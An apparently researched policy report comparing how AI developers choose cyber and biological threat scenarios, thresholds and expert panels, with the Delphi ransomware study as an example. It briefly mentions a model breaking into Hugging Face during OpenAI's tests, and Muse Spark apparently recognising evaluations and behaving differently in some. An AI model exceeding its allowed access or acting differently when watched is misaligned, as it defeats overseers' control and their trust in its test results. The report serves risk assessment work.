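
The companies' own thresholds put less weight on common attacks. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), threat modelling typically starts with the most severe outcomes, as Meta's does. Analysts can identify these outcomes from historical precedents, such as NotPetya and the Morris Worm, or ask experts to imagine them.

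The Forum compared its members' thresholds as of January 2026 and found them converging on two scenarios. In one, a model significantly helps people with limited cybersecurity skills to carry out sophisticated, destructive attacks, which would increase the number of dangerous attackers. In the other, an AI system carries out an attack from beginning to end without human help. Human working hours would then no longer limit attacks, since one system could work on many targets at once and never stop.

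The companies agree less than this suggests. The comparison covers six companies, half as many as METR counted with published policies. In the thresholds that the Forum reproduces, only Amazon and Microsoft specify how skilled the attacker is, and Amazon's attacker is "moderately skilled", with roughly an undergraduate's understanding of offensive operations. Google DeepMind's threshold is enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale", with no mention of skill or automation. Most of the companies do agree that a model's ability to discover zero-day vulnerabilities is a sign of danger.

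Most of the frameworks also give little coverage to highly skilled and well-funded attackers, such as the hacking units of major states. The Forum suggests that these groups may gain less from AI at first, but notes that they could do the most harm. A small improvement to a capable team might matter more than a large improvement to a beginner. SaferAI's list covers these attackers better, since three of its nine scenarios involve actors at OC4 or OC5.

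OpenAI's two thresholds both describe what the model can do, without mentioning the attacker's skill or the size of the harm:

- **High:** the model removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. It could do this by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that are useful in real operations.
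- **Critical:** the model, equipped with tools, can find zero-day vulnerabilities of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, and develop working exploits for them without human help. Alternatively, given only a broad goal, it can devise and carry out new strategies for attacking well-defended targets from beginning to end.

Both levels therefore include full automation. They differ mainly in the strength of the target's defences, the novelty of the attack and how much a person has to tell the model. None of these has a sharp boundary. "Reasonably hardened" is especially vague, and the Forum admits that companies haven't agreed on what counts as best-practice security.

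OpenAI seems to deal with this vagueness by acting before it is sure. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) explains that the company had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High. After new test results and expert assessments of Astra, it could not rule out a Critical rating. It tightened security and paused internal work that didn't yet meet the new requirements more than three weeks before it designated Astra as Critical.

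### How Meta rewrote its cyber outcomes

Meta's first cyber outcome, Cyber 1, shows how much a scenario depends on its wording. In the first version of its framework, Meta (2025) defined it as the automated, end-to-end compromise of a company-sized network protected by best practices such as installing every update and using multi-factor authentication. The 2026 version covers any model that makes it substantially easier or cheaper to carry out a cyberattack that causes large-scale casualties or significant financial loss.

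Dropping the full-automation requirement widens the scenario most. The old wording excluded a gang that used a model for the difficult stages and did the rest by hand. Now the model only has to contribute substantially. Cyber 1 used to match the Forum's second scenario, and now also covers much of the first.

The new wording also lowers the standard of the target's defences to what is "typical for that class of environment", so a poorly maintained hospital network can qualify if most hospital networks are poorly maintained. This is sensible, because attackers have no reason to choose well-protected victims when weaker ones will do. But it makes the scenario harder to turn into a test. Engineers can build a fully updated network from a checklist, whereas they have to find out what is typical, and the answer differs between a bank and a water company. Meta's list of capabilities for the scenario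 also still includes running intrusions in "hardened" networks without setting off alarms, which an attack on a typical target would not always require.

The requirement for casualties or financial loss narrows the scenario. The old outcome required only that the model compromise the network, although Meta's general criteria already required catastrophic harm. Under the new wording, a model that broke into a well-defended company by itself but did little damage would no longer be enough. It is unclear how much narrower the scenario is, because Meta sets no figure for "significant financial loss".

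Meta also changed the price comparison. Previously, the attack had to cost significantly less than the same service on the black market, or take only a short time. Meta now compares it with what would be feasible without frontier AI. Investigators can sometimes observe black-market prices, but the baseline would shift if those prices fell as criminals adopted AI, which they may. The new comparison avoids this problem, but someone has to estimate the cost.

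The other two cyber outcomes changed in similar ways. Cyber 2 concerns the automated discovery and exploitation of zero-day vulnerabilities in popular software. Meta has removed the condition that the model must find and exploit the flaws before defenders can find and patch them, and added the requirement for serious harm. The scenario still involves flaws that would take a team of human experts a month or more, on average, to find. Cyber 3 concerns very large-scale fraud, such as scams in which criminals build a relationship with the victim over weeks. In 2025 the scenario had the model automating the whole scam. It now covers a model that automates only parts of the scam, such as choosing victims or moving the money, and the outcome also includes extortion.

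### Familiar attacks and new ones

SaferAI and DeepMind both favour attacks that have been common in the past, because there are figures for how often these attacks happen, how often they work and what they cost. Without those figures, nobody can say how much difference AI has made. Meta made a related argument in 2025, saying it wanted to focus on the most urgent outcomes and avoid spreading its efforts over theoretical risks. Familiar attacks also matter if AI multiplies them, as OpenAI fears, and DeepMind's researchers thought in 2025 that AI was mainly adding speed and scale.

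Choosing scenarios by prevalence can miss the worst attacks, which often have few precedents. Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges and came to light in 2010, is now one of DeepMind's case studies, but an analyst using this method in 2009 would have had little reason to include anything like it.

SaferAI's realism rule makes this problem worse. It excludes attacks by hobbyists on critical infrastructure because hobbyists can't currently carry them out. But the Forum finds companies converging on two dangers, and one of them is a model that lets unskilled people carry out destructive attacks. The least skilled infrastructure attacker in SaferAI's nine scenarios is at OC4, so the scenarios can't show whether that danger is getting closer. The paired scenarios do test whether attackers can reach harder targets, but only for attackers who are already quite capable.

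Murray and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty, giving the example of amateur hackers attacking the control systems of a uranium-processing plant. The baseline numbers of such attackers and attempts are both zero, so AI's effect cannot be expressed as a multiple of the baseline. Modellers would have to estimate absolute numbers instead, which is less certain. Murray and colleagues add that a wholly new kind of attack would need yet another method.

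The categories can also exclude cases before the rules are applied. SaferAI's scale classifies operations carried out by people and institutions, which makes sense for a study of misuse. It has no category for attacks by an AI system itself, such as the model that broke into Hugging Face during OpenAI's tests.

Past attacks are still useful here if analysts study what stopped the attackers as well as what they did. Analysts can learn which stages an amateur would fail at without a record of amateurs sabotaging power stations. For example, they could take SaferAI's OC4 sabotage scenario, replace the actor with an OC1 hobbyist, and ask experts where the attack would fail. Developers could use the answers to decide which capabilities to test for, even though the likely number of such attacks would remain a guess. DeepMind's survey came close to this, but its questions were about a Google professional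 rather than a hobbyist.

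## How are engineered-pathogen scenarios selected and built?

AI developers rely mainly on expert judgement to construct biological attack scenarios, because sophisticated biological attacks have almost no successful precedents in modern times. Analysts who model cyberattacks, by contrast, can start from thousands of recorded attempts. The biological scenarios differ in the attackers' skill and resources, the harm their weapon could do, and whether its agent (the pathogen or toxin it spreads) is already known or new.

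### Skill, severity and novelty

Meta combines these dimensions into three outcomes. In CB 1, people with low or moderate skill obtain known weapons of medium impact. A small cell might succeed at laboratory work it couldn't do before, or make an otherwise weak attack more harmful. In CB 2, a well-resourced, highly skilled group obtains a high-impact weapon, either by producing an existing agent at scale or by upgrading a weaker one to match it. In CB 3, a group with extensive resources speeds up the development of an agent with significant new capabilities. Meta doesn't define "medium impact", but its criteria include only large-scale, devastating outcomes, so the term presumably covers weapons that are still devastating but less destructive than the worst ones.

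Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect from 8 July, has two thresholds, one for "non-novel" weapons and one for "novel" weapons. Anthropic also calls them CB-1 and CB-2, which can be confusing because its CB-2 is closest to Meta's CB 3. The table also includes OpenAI's two levels, which the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) reproduces in full, and Google DeepMind's single level from September 2025. Nearly all of these tiers also cover chemical weapons.

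| Tier | Actor | Severity | Known or novel agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta CB 1 | Small cells with low or moderate skill | Medium | Known |
| Meta CB 2 | Well-resourced, highly skilled group | High | Known, or upgraded to match a known one |
| Meta CB 3 | Highly skilled group with extensive resources | High | Novel |
| Anthropic CB-1 | Individuals or groups with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | Serious potential for catastrophic damage | Known |
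| Anthropic CB-2 | Well-resourced team without a world-leading specialist | Comparable to the COVID-19 pandemic, or worse | Novel |
| OpenAI High | "Novices" with a basic relevant technical background | Not specified | Known |
| OpenAI Critical | An expert, or nobody at all if the model can do the whole job with tools | "Highly dangerous" if an expert does the work | Novel, or a known regulated agent if the model works alone |
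| Google DeepMind CBRN uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" | Not specified |

User skill, severity and novelty tend to rise together in these tiers, so some combinations fall between one tier and the next. For example, a model might help trained biologists produce a known high-impact weapon but give advice too technical for novices to use. It would fit Meta's CB 2 but wouldn't clearly reach either of OpenAI's levels, since High requires help to novices and help to an expert counts towards Critical only if the threat is novel. Anthropic's thresholds leave a similar gap. The gap matters if novices fail for lack of laboratory skill, though a model that helps experts will often help novices too.

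Anthropic has changed the actor in its upper tier more than once. In March 2025 it added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes. By April 2026 the example was a "moderately resourced expert-backed team", and a model only had to "significantly help" it make a weapon far more damaging than COVID-19. Anthropic then conceded that many models already met this test if it was read literally. In May it revised the threshold "to better track the threat model of concern" (Anthropic, 2026).

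The current wording concerns a team that has, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities, but would normally still have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred specialists in the world. A model reaches the threshold if it can replace that specialist from design through to deployment. This standard is harder to meet than "significantly help", although the weapon now only has to be about as destructive as COVID-19.

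### A scenario that three companies share

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, look for a common minimum threshold that outsiders could audit. They compare Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and adapt SaferAI's method of describing an attack by its actor, target and vector.

The target is always a civilian population, because biological scenarios usually concern mass casualties. The actors fall into four levels: novices with basic scientific training, semi-skilled people with roughly a master's degree, expert teams with PhDs and laboratory access, and state programmes. The vector ranges from a known agent to a novel one. Five scenarios are chosen from these combinations, and two are central. A novice using a known agent represents AI companies' lower tiers, and an expert team with an enhanced or novel agent represents the upper ones. Two more scenarios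 test the edges of the tiers, and the fifth, a state programme, lies beyond them.

Fixing the target shortens the list, but it leaves out differences in how quickly health systems would notice and contain an outbreak. The vector also merges severity with novelty, so none of the five scenarios has a skilled group producing a known high-impact agent at scale, a case that makes up half of Meta's CB 2.

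The shared scenario is a novice working with a known agent. It closely matches Anthropic's CB-1 and OpenAI's High level. Google DeepMind's level mentions resources but not expertise, and Anterola and colleagues infer that "low to medium resourced" implies a similar level of skill. The inference is weak because an expert microbiologist with little money would also fit the description.

Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that the companies agree only in their wording. The companies have reached different verdicts on their models. Anthropic provisionally treated Claude Opus 4 as having crossed CB-1 in May 2025, and OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High later that year, both as a precaution. In November, Google DeepMind judged that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached its own threshold. The models may have differed in capability, or Google DeepMind may have required more evidence. The thresholds are too loose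 for an outsider to tell which.

For the stages of the attack, Anterola and colleagues began with a five-stage process from OpenAI: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. They checked it against pathway models from two biosecurity organisations, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and Gryphon Scientific, and settled on six stages, each with a main barrier:

- ideation: information
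- acquisition: physical access and screening
- enhancement: hands-on skill
- formulation: hands-on skill
- delivery: physical and operational difficulty
- evasion: institutions that detect or trace an attack

This list suits the expert scenario better than the shared one. Enhancement means altering an agent, which a novice who uses a known agent may not need to do. An analyst following SaferAI's rule of keeping only essential stages would often drop it from the novice's pathway. Evasion includes getting past screening, which is already a barrier to acquisition, so an analyst could count that obstacle twice. An attacker who doesn't care whether the attack is traced afterwards could also skip part of the evasion stage.

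Anterola and colleagues multiply the chances of success at each stage, as SaferAI does for cyberattacks. They define each chance for a particular kind of actor who has already completed the earlier stages, because a team that can manage one laboratory stage is more likely to manage the next. They treat acquisition and delivery differently because an attacker may have more than one option at each, and a modeller who considers only one option will underestimate the attacker's chances.

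### Where an attack might fail

Help with an easy stage adds little while a bottleneck remains, as in the criminal gang's attack. If ideation is the easy stage, a biological scenario depends heavily on whether a model can help with obstacles other than a lack of information.

One of these obstacles is hands-on skill, or tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and often can't put into words. It includes an individual's physical technique and a working group's shared know-how. Anterola and colleagues treat it as the main barrier to enhancement and formulation. An analyst can test whether it is the bottleneck by assuming the actor has perfect written instructions, then asking experts where that actor would still fail.

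Researchers disagree about how long this barrier will last. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) conclude in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* that AI currently helps mainly with digital tasks and that physical execution remains a substantial barrier. They also describe an analysis arguing that others have overstated this barrier, because current models can accurately guide someone through demanding laboratory work. The AI system CRISPR-GPT has helped junior researchers carry out successful gene-editing experiments, but they were not complete beginners. A randomised trial with novices found no significant improvement in completing laboratory tasks.

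Meta seems to have shifted its scenarios towards knowledge. In 2025, its cells of low-skilled attackers had to acquire "scientific and operational capabilities", and one scenario required them to carry out complex laboratory work consistently. The 2026 version mentions only scientific capabilities, although the attackers must still succeed at the work. The main exception is in the scenarios for upgraded and novel agents, where the enabling capabilities include using biological design tools (specialised programs for designing biological molecules).

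Materials and facilities are the other obstacle, mainly at the acquisition and delivery stages. A model can explain what someone would need but doesn't supply it. The Frontier Model Forum therefore recommends using the novice threshold mainly to decide when to investigate further or add safeguards. This barrier could also weaken if automated laboratories can carry out work from written instructions, because some physical problems would then become problems of information, which models are better at solving. For this reason, Anterola and colleagues treat the physical and hands-on barriers as a temporary assumption that needs continued checking.

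Because there have been few past attacks, the obstacles an attacker would face are harder to identify. Cybersecurity experts can check their estimates against breach reports, but biologists have to imagine how a novice would fare at a stage that no novice may ever have attempted. It is also unclear from the record whether attacks are rare because they are difficult or because very few people want to carry them out. A model that makes the work easier could greatly increase the risk if difficulty is the main bottleneck, but if intent is, the model will increase the risk less than an analysis of the stages suggests.

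Because of this lack of evidence, Anterola and colleagues don't propose a biological threshold that companies could use now. For cyber, they suggest requiring stronger safeguards as soon as a model completes a particular simulated network attack even once. For biology, no widely validated test covers the whole pathway and is still hard for the best models. They say a future biological threshold should be based on a rise in the attacker's overall chance of success that comes from acquisition, formulation and delivery.

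They leave out ideation because models already do so well on tests of it that further progress is uninformative. They leave out enhancement for the same reason, but this is harder to justify because they classify its main barrier as hands-on skill and find that models can still improve on the relevant tests. Their threshold would also miss some attacks that count as catastrophic under California's law, because their scenarios involve far more casualties than the law's minimum.

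### Lone actors, groups, insiders and states

The same advice can help some attackers much more than others. According to Chan and colleagues, lone actors gain mainly information and help with troubleshooting, and may still fail at the physical work. An organised group can pool its members' skills and equipment, so it has a better chance of turning that information into a weapon. States and similarly equipped groups, like the state hacking units in cyber scenarios, may gain proportionally less but could do more with it.

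Insiders need their own scenario because they can get around verification, authorisation and monitoring. A company might restrict its most capable biological model to approved researchers. This would keep out most novices, but not a researcher who already had approval. If a scenario specified only "a malicious user", a safeguard that worked against outsiders could seem adequate against everyone.

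*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) proposes describing threat actors more precisely, using six attributes: skill with AI, prior knowledge of the subject, organisation, existing equipment and facilities, money, and time. Each attribute has four or five levels. One worked example is a radicalised graduate researcher in microbiology who acts alone, has less than $1,000 and access to a shared university laboratory, and has been pursuing the plan for several months.

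This person is both a lone actor and an insider, so the two categories can overlap. Because the researcher already has much of the relevant knowledge, a biology quiz would reveal little about how far a model could help. Zhang suggests testing whether the model can help with planning, and recruiting participants with real expertise instead of undergraduates.

An attribute is easy to get wrong even in a detailed profile. Zhang describes the researcher as having little experience of AI beyond consumer products, but assigns a skill level at which people run models on systems they control. This matters because a developer can monitor its own chatbot but not a model that someone has downloaded. The six attributes also allow 12,500 combinations, so a company that adopted the scheme would still need a rule for choosing among them.

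Company policies are much less specific. Nvidia's doesn't describe an attacker, and Anthropic's has become vaguer about less skilled attackers. In the version that the Frontier Model Forum quoted in May 2025, the company assumed that these attackers had funding, up to a year to work and no specialised expertise at the start. The current CB-1 threshold mentions only their technical background, so two testing teams could both follow it and give their participants very different amounts of time.

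### Are novices or experts the greater concern?

In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum found that developers fully agreed only on the importance of measuring how much a model helps low-skilled actors. Far more people have basic scientific training than the expertise to make a biological weapon, so lowering the skill requirement could greatly increase the number of potential attackers. Low-skilled actors also know the least, so a model can supply more of what they lack.

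The argument for concentrating on experts is that a skilled group may already have the laboratory experience and equipment that novices lack for the later stages of an attack, so it may be missing only one piece of knowledge. Such a group could also attempt a novel weapon, against which existing defences may be less effective. This is roughly the situation in Anthropic's CB-2, where a capable team lacks only a rare specialist.

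The disagreement depends on how many novices and experts would attempt an attack, how much a model would help them, and how many people their weapons would kill. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10,000 novices make an attempt and a model raises each one's chance of success from zero to one in 100,000. The expected number of successful attacks rises by 0.1. It also rises by 0.1 if ten expert teams make an attempt and the model raises each team's chance from 2% to 3%. If the experts' weapon would kill a hundred times as many people, the experts account for about 99% of the additional deaths. But if there were a thousand times as many novices and nothing else changed, the novices would account for most of them. Nobody has good figures for how many people would try, so this calculation can't settle the dispute.

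OpenAI's High level also doesn't specify how many novices a model must enable to make a weapon. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that it's unclear whether the threshold is 0.01% of novices or all of them. In a group of 10,000, that could mean one person or all 10,000.

The debate also tends to overlook people between novice and expert. Chan and colleagues think that users with basic university training in biology may benefit more than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Experts in neighbouring fields could use a model to learn what their own training left out. Zhang's graduate researcher is also in this middle group. Anterola and colleagues include semi-skilled people only to test the upper edge of the novice tier. These people probably deserve a separate scenario, since they may have both laboratory access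 and gaps in their knowledge that a model can fill.

Whether a model helps experts now matters more to Anthropic's and OpenAI's decisions than whether it helps novices. Both companies already treat their leading models as having reached the lower tier, so more evidence that a model helps novices may not change its safeguards. Evidence that it helps experts could move it into the upper tier, where OpenAI requires safeguards during development, even for a model it doesn't plan to release. Yet many evaluations still focus on novices, according to Anterola and colleagues, which makes progress towards the upper tier hard to track.

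Microsoft's framework, as the Forum reproduced it in 2025, covers both novel and known threats at each of its top two levels, Critical and High. A model is Critical if it gives an expert meaningful help with a highly dangerous novel threat, or if it significantly lowers the barriers to a low-skilled actor making and using a known one. A model is High if it helps an expert with a novel threat or a medium-skilled actor with a known one. A model is Medium if it gives an expert some help with a known threat, a case that falls between OpenAI's two levels.

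## What do internal and external experts do in a threat modelling exercise?

In a threat modelling exercise, a developer's staff and invited specialists work out how a model could contribute to a catastrophe and what evidence would show that it can. Their judgement affects which tests the developer runs and how it interprets the results. Meta outlines the whole process and notes that the format may vary.

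### From trigger to release decision

Meta runs these exercises periodically, whether or not a particular model is causing concern. It also runs one if a model seems likely to contribute substantially to a catastrophe, or if new capabilities might create new kinds of risk. To get early warning, staff write down what they expect a new model to do, how they plan to release it and how much computing power it will need. They then compare the model with similar ones, including other companies', and use its progress during development to decide when to test further.

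A new release plan can also change which scenarios need attention. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* (April 2026) concentrates on CB 1 and CB 2, the company's two outcomes involving weapons no worse than known ones, because people could use the model only through Meta's own products. Meta postponed a full assessment of novel weapons until a later release required one. In July, it opened the next version to outside developers, who could connect the model to their own tools. The summary of biological and chemical results in the *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) still rates CB 1 and CB 2 "high" before safeguards, but gives no separate rating for novel weapons.

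The exercise starts with a workshop, where experts look for catastrophic outcomes or threat scenarios that aren't yet on Meta's list. If they find any, staff design tests for them. For large-scale fraud, for example, internal and external experts study how scammers work now and identify the biggest bottlenecks that AI might remove. Meta then creates a test for each relevant capability and decides what score would count as high risk.

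Meta's Chief AI Officer and Director of Alignment and Risk use the test results to assign the model's initial risk level. Once the safeguards are in place, Meta assesses the residual risk, usually through another threat modelling exercise. Participants judge how much an attacker could still gain from the protected model, considering the test results, how well the safeguards held up and any incidents involving similar models. One of the two executives then approves the release or asks for more testing or stronger safeguards.

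| Step | What people do | Meta's wording on outside experts |
|---|---|---|
| Workshop | Look for new outcomes and scenarios | "Where relevant" |
| Test design | Create tests for the new scenarios | "Where relevant" |
| Risk assessment | Judge the risks and plan safeguards | "Where appropriate" |
| Residual-risk exercise | Judge what an attacker could still do | Not mentioned at this step |
| Release decision | Approve, delay or ask for changes | Not mentioned at this step |

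Meta also says that it runs threat modelling exercises with outside experts "where appropriate", which may include the residual-risk exercise. It says more firmly that external experts help to develop the tests of its chemical and biological safeguards, and that assessing certain catastrophic risks will "necessarily" involve government officials.

An outside opinion would be especially valuable in the residual-risk exercise. Meta rated both Muse models as high risk before safeguards, and released them because it judged that the safeguards had reduced the risk. A well-run workshop at the start would not have made up for a mistake in that judgement.

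### What each group knows

Model developers know what a model can do with good tools and instructions, and how the company plans to release it. They are less likely to know what attackers find difficult. Security practitioners can tell them which defences are typical and where intrusions usually stall. The Frontier Model Forum suggests bringing the two groups together in workshops and writing down what they assume about the attacker's tools, skills and resources. Without that record, two people can agree that an attack is feasible without realising that they have different attackers in mind, such as a teenager and a state.

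Biologists can judge whether a model's advice would work in a laboratory and where someone following it would probably fail. But a biologist may know little about how a hostile group raises money, recruits members or avoids attention. Weapons specialists can describe past programmes and the work that remains after the laboratory stage. Intelligence specialists may know who has tried to obtain biological weapons and why they stopped. This could help settle whether biological attacks are rare because they are difficult or because few people intend to carry them out.

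Some of the knowledge needed for threat modelling is secret, as it is for nuclear weapons, and government officials are the obvious people to supply it. However, an official may be able to tell a company that a scenario is unrealistic but not explain why, so the company has to accept a conclusion it can't check.

A company's lawyers and compliance staff can stop it from breaking its own rules, but it isn't their job to judge whether the attack scenarios are realistic. For Muse Spark, the two executives consulted Meta's Legal, Policy, Risk and Compliance teams, and the review covered the scope of the release and whether the safeguards met legal and policy requirements.

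### Workshops, tabletop exercises and structured estimates

Experts can contribute in several formats, each suited to different questions. In a scenario-planning workshop, they consider how new AI capabilities might lead to new methods of attack, and they produce a list of scenarios. Workshops are good for finding possibilities, but a vivid scenario can get more attention than a likely one.

In a tabletop exercise, a facilitator reveals a prewritten scenario in stages, and participants decide what they would do at each stage. For cyberattacks, the Forum suggests incidents that combine AI misuse with traditional hacking techniques.

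Suppose one team plays a criminal gang attacking a hospital, while others play the hospital and the model's developer. The developer notices the misuse and closes the gang's account, but the gang switches to a model it has downloaded. The developer's team then realises it doesn't know whom to warn at the hospital. In a biological version of the exercise, a supplier might report a suspicious order to the developer, whose staff would have to decide whether they could give the authorities a user's conversations.

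Both exercises would show gaps in the participants' plans, but they would not show that the attack was feasible, because the facilitator decided in advance what the model could do. To find out whether a model can complete a stage, a company has to test the model.

In a structured estimate, experts answer the same precisely worded questions, usually with numbers. For example, they might estimate the chance that a gang breaks into a small company's network, with and without help from a particular AI model. This reveals disagreements that often go unnoticed in a workshop, where people who all call a risk "significant" may have very different probabilities in mind. But someone must first choose the scenario and divide it into stages, and experts who think the scenario itself is wrong can't express that objection in a numerical estimate.

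### A Delphi study of one ransomware attack

In a Delphi study, experts make estimates separately, learn what the others think and why, and then estimate again. Murray and colleagues used this method for one of SaferAI's nine cyber scenarios, in which a skilled criminal group attacks a small company with ransomware. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part.

The experts estimated how the attack would change as AI improved. The scenario had ten parts, such as the number of attackers and the chance of getting into the network. The experts estimated each part for attackers who had a model that could solve a given task from a cybersecurity benchmark. They did this for five tasks of increasing difficulty, which made 50 questions.

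For every question, the experts gave their best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. Each expert gave 200 numbers per round in this way, and also explained their reasoning. The researchers warn that the process can take weeks or months.

Between the rounds, the experts discussed their estimates in an online meeting led by superforecasters, who have unusually accurate prediction records. Experts can use a meeting like this to tell real disagreements from misunderstandings. One expert might estimate that 200 groups carry out such attacks and another 2,000 only because the second is counting everyone who rents ransomware from a larger gang. The experts then gave their final estimates separately, which made it easier for them to disagree with the group.

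The experts disagreed most about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage from each attack, and these disagreements grew as the benchmark tasks became harder. Their estimates of the chance of success at each stage varied much less, and didn't vary more for harder tasks. The difference may be partly mathematical, since a probability can't exceed 100% but the number of attackers has no fixed limit. The experts may also have been unsure how a very capable model would affect real-world crime.

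Most tests of a model give evidence on whether it could help with a stage of an attack, the question the experts already disagreed about least. Better tests of this kind would do little to settle how many more criminals would attack or how much damage they would do, because the answers also depend on criminals' motives and victims' defences.

The study also showed how hard it is to tell which experts to trust. An expert whose estimate is far from the group's average has some reason to be less certain, so Murray and colleagues checked whether experts gave wider ranges in those cases. They calculated a correlation for each expert, where 1 would mean that the range always widened with distance from the average and 0 would mean no relationship. The correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8 and averaged 0.38, so some experts seem to have been overconfident or underconfident.

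However, this tests consistency, not accuracy. It assumes that everyone has the same information, but an outlier who knows something the others don't has good reason to be confident. The researchers acknowledge that all nine experts could be far from the truth.

Some answers look like simple mistakes. One expert's estimate for attackers with AI was a third of the baseline figure for attackers without it, apparently because the expert overlooked the baseline. Another gave identical estimates for all five tasks on one question. Busy experts may not be able to answer fifty questions carefully, but with fewer questions the description of the attack would be less detailed.

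### Replacing the experts with language models

Because human panels are slow and expensive, Murray and colleagues also tried simulated experts. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic language model, descriptions of five cybersecurity experts and asked it to answer as each one. For the ransomware scenario, they could compare the results with the human panel's.

The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never differed by more than 15%. Their estimates of quantities were often lower than the humans', by as much as 70%. These gaps grow when a modeller multiplies the estimates together. For example, if three quantities were each 70% too low, their product would be about 97% too low. In the study, the humans' estimates of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as high as the simulated experts'.

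Nobody knows which group was right, because there is no record of how benchmark scores translate into ransomware damage. The model's agreement with humans on probabilities is encouraging, but they would also agree if the model had learned the same conventional wisdom as the panel. A company should be especially careful about using the lower figures to justify a release.

The simulated experts also disagreed less than the humans did. This may not reflect a firmer consensus, because a single model played all five roles and its errors could easily have appeared in every answer. A second round barely improved the model's estimates. Human panels usually gain more from discussion, perhaps because their members know different things.

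The simulated experts also sometimes predicted less risk from a model that could solve a harder task. This makes little sense, since the prompt specified that the model could solve all the easier tasks too. The humans' estimates of total risk rose steadily with task difficulty, but seeing all the tasks together may have encouraged them to give rising numbers.

For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI used simulated experts, and one human cybersecurity expert checked the results for implausible values. Although this is a reasonable way to get a first draft of thousands of estimates, it is much weaker evidence than nine human panels would be, because a single reviewer may catch an absurd number but can easily miss a plausible one that is too low.

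### What Meta discloses about who took part

Meta promises to publish a preparedness report with each major release. These reports are supposed to cover the time and resources spent on testing, the access that internal and external evaluators had, and the internal process that led to the decision. Meta doesn't promise to list the people who took part in threat modelling.

In the first Muse Spark report, Meta identifies the two executives by title as the key decision-makers. It names the internal teams they consulted but mentions no outsiders in its account of how they reached and approved the risk ratings. Outsiders did take part in the testing. Apollo Research, for example, found that Muse Spark more often showed signs of recognising that it was being tested than any model Apollo had previously examined. Meta investigated and found evidence that this had affected the model's behaviour in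 three of 20 evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous capabilities or influenced the launch.

Apollo's finding shows why outside testing is useful. A model that recognises a test might behave better than usual, and later judgements about its safety would rest on misleading results. But testing a finished model, as Apollo did, is a different job from choosing the scenarios.

In the Muse Spark 1.1 report, Meta credits consultants with "decades of experience in biodefense and biosecurity" who helped it model threats, design experiments and interpret the results. In that passage, Meta doesn't name them, say how many there were or explain whether they agreed with the final rating. It does name several organisations that built tests. SecureBio helped to develop tests of practical biology, the AI company Faculty worked on tests involving biological design tools, and the security company Irregular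 supplied simulated cyberattacks.

Irregular's *Assessing Meta’s Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the first Muse Spark model solved four of six hard or expert-level challenges at least once, but couldn't complete a full attack scenario. Irregular considers this consistent with Meta's conclusion about cyber risk. The agreement supports Meta's reading of the results, but it supports the choice of tests less strongly, since Irregular designed them.

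The early exercises matter more because Meta reuses their results. In the *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report*, Meta tests another version of the model on a subset of the evaluations and keeps the original high rating. The Muse Spark 1.1 assessment reuses the biological and chemical scenarios and much of the cyber test suite. If the original experts missed a scenario, assessments of later models could miss it too.

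### Choosing the experts and checking their work

A developer that chooses its own experts may favour people who share its assumptions, even without meaning to. Paid consultants may also hesitate to give advice that would delay a profitable release. Meta's framework does little to prevent these problems, because the company decides when outside expertise is relevant. Meta does promise employees a confidential way to report breaches of the framework or serious dangers to the public, with protection from retaliation. A consultant who thought the company had ignored a warning would need a similar channel and similar protection.

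One remedy is for an independent body to choose the panel and let its members publish their own conclusions, including any dissent. The main drawback is the time this would take, since the experts would need access to an unreleased model and would have to study it before the company made its decision. Suitable people are also scarce. Murray and colleagues needed experts who understood both AI and cybersecurity, and nearly four in five of those they approached didn't take part. Excluding everyone who had worked for an AI company would leave even fewer.

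Independent experts can still share blind spots. Irregular's attack scenarios appear in both OpenAI's and Meta's published results, and an Irregular researcher co-authored SaferAI's study. This isn't improper, but several assessments could rest on one company's idea of a realistic attack, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than it seems.

A private first round of estimates helps because experts commit to their answers before they hear the most confident person in the room. It doesn't help if they all start from the same flawed scenario. SaferAI asked experts to review baseline models its researchers had already built, and Murray and colleagues recognise that the finished numbers may have influenced the reviewers. They suggest having several experts build their own models separately, then try to agree. This would probably reveal more hidden assumptions, but it would take several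 times as much expert time for each scenario.

Confidentiality makes all these problems harder to detect. Anterola and colleagues complain that companies often rely on private tests, so outsiders struggle to verify whether a model has crossed a threshold. The common, auditable thresholds they propose would help, but an open method can still contain weak judgements. They chose the values in their own cyber calculation as an illustration, and say that a mature version should instead use structured expert estimates, historical data and audited tests.

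SaferAI publishes detailed estimates along with the experts' reasons, so a critic can identify which number seems wrong. Publishing this much detail works fairly well for ransomware, because attackers already know the stages and defenders benefit from discussing them. With a biological weapon, a precise account of where attackers fail could help an attacker. A small group of reviewers with security clearance could read the full scenario and publish only their verdict. The public would then have to trust the reviewers, many of whom might come from the same few government programmes.

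Companies could disclose much more about the participants without revealing anything dangerous. Meta could state how many outside experts attended each exercise, what fields they came from, who paid them and whether any disagreed with the final rating. Some biodefence specialists may have good reasons to stay anonymous, but a company can describe their expertise without naming them. The residual-risk exercise would be the best place to start, since outsiders know least about who takes part in it.

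## How is a cyberattack scenario simulated?

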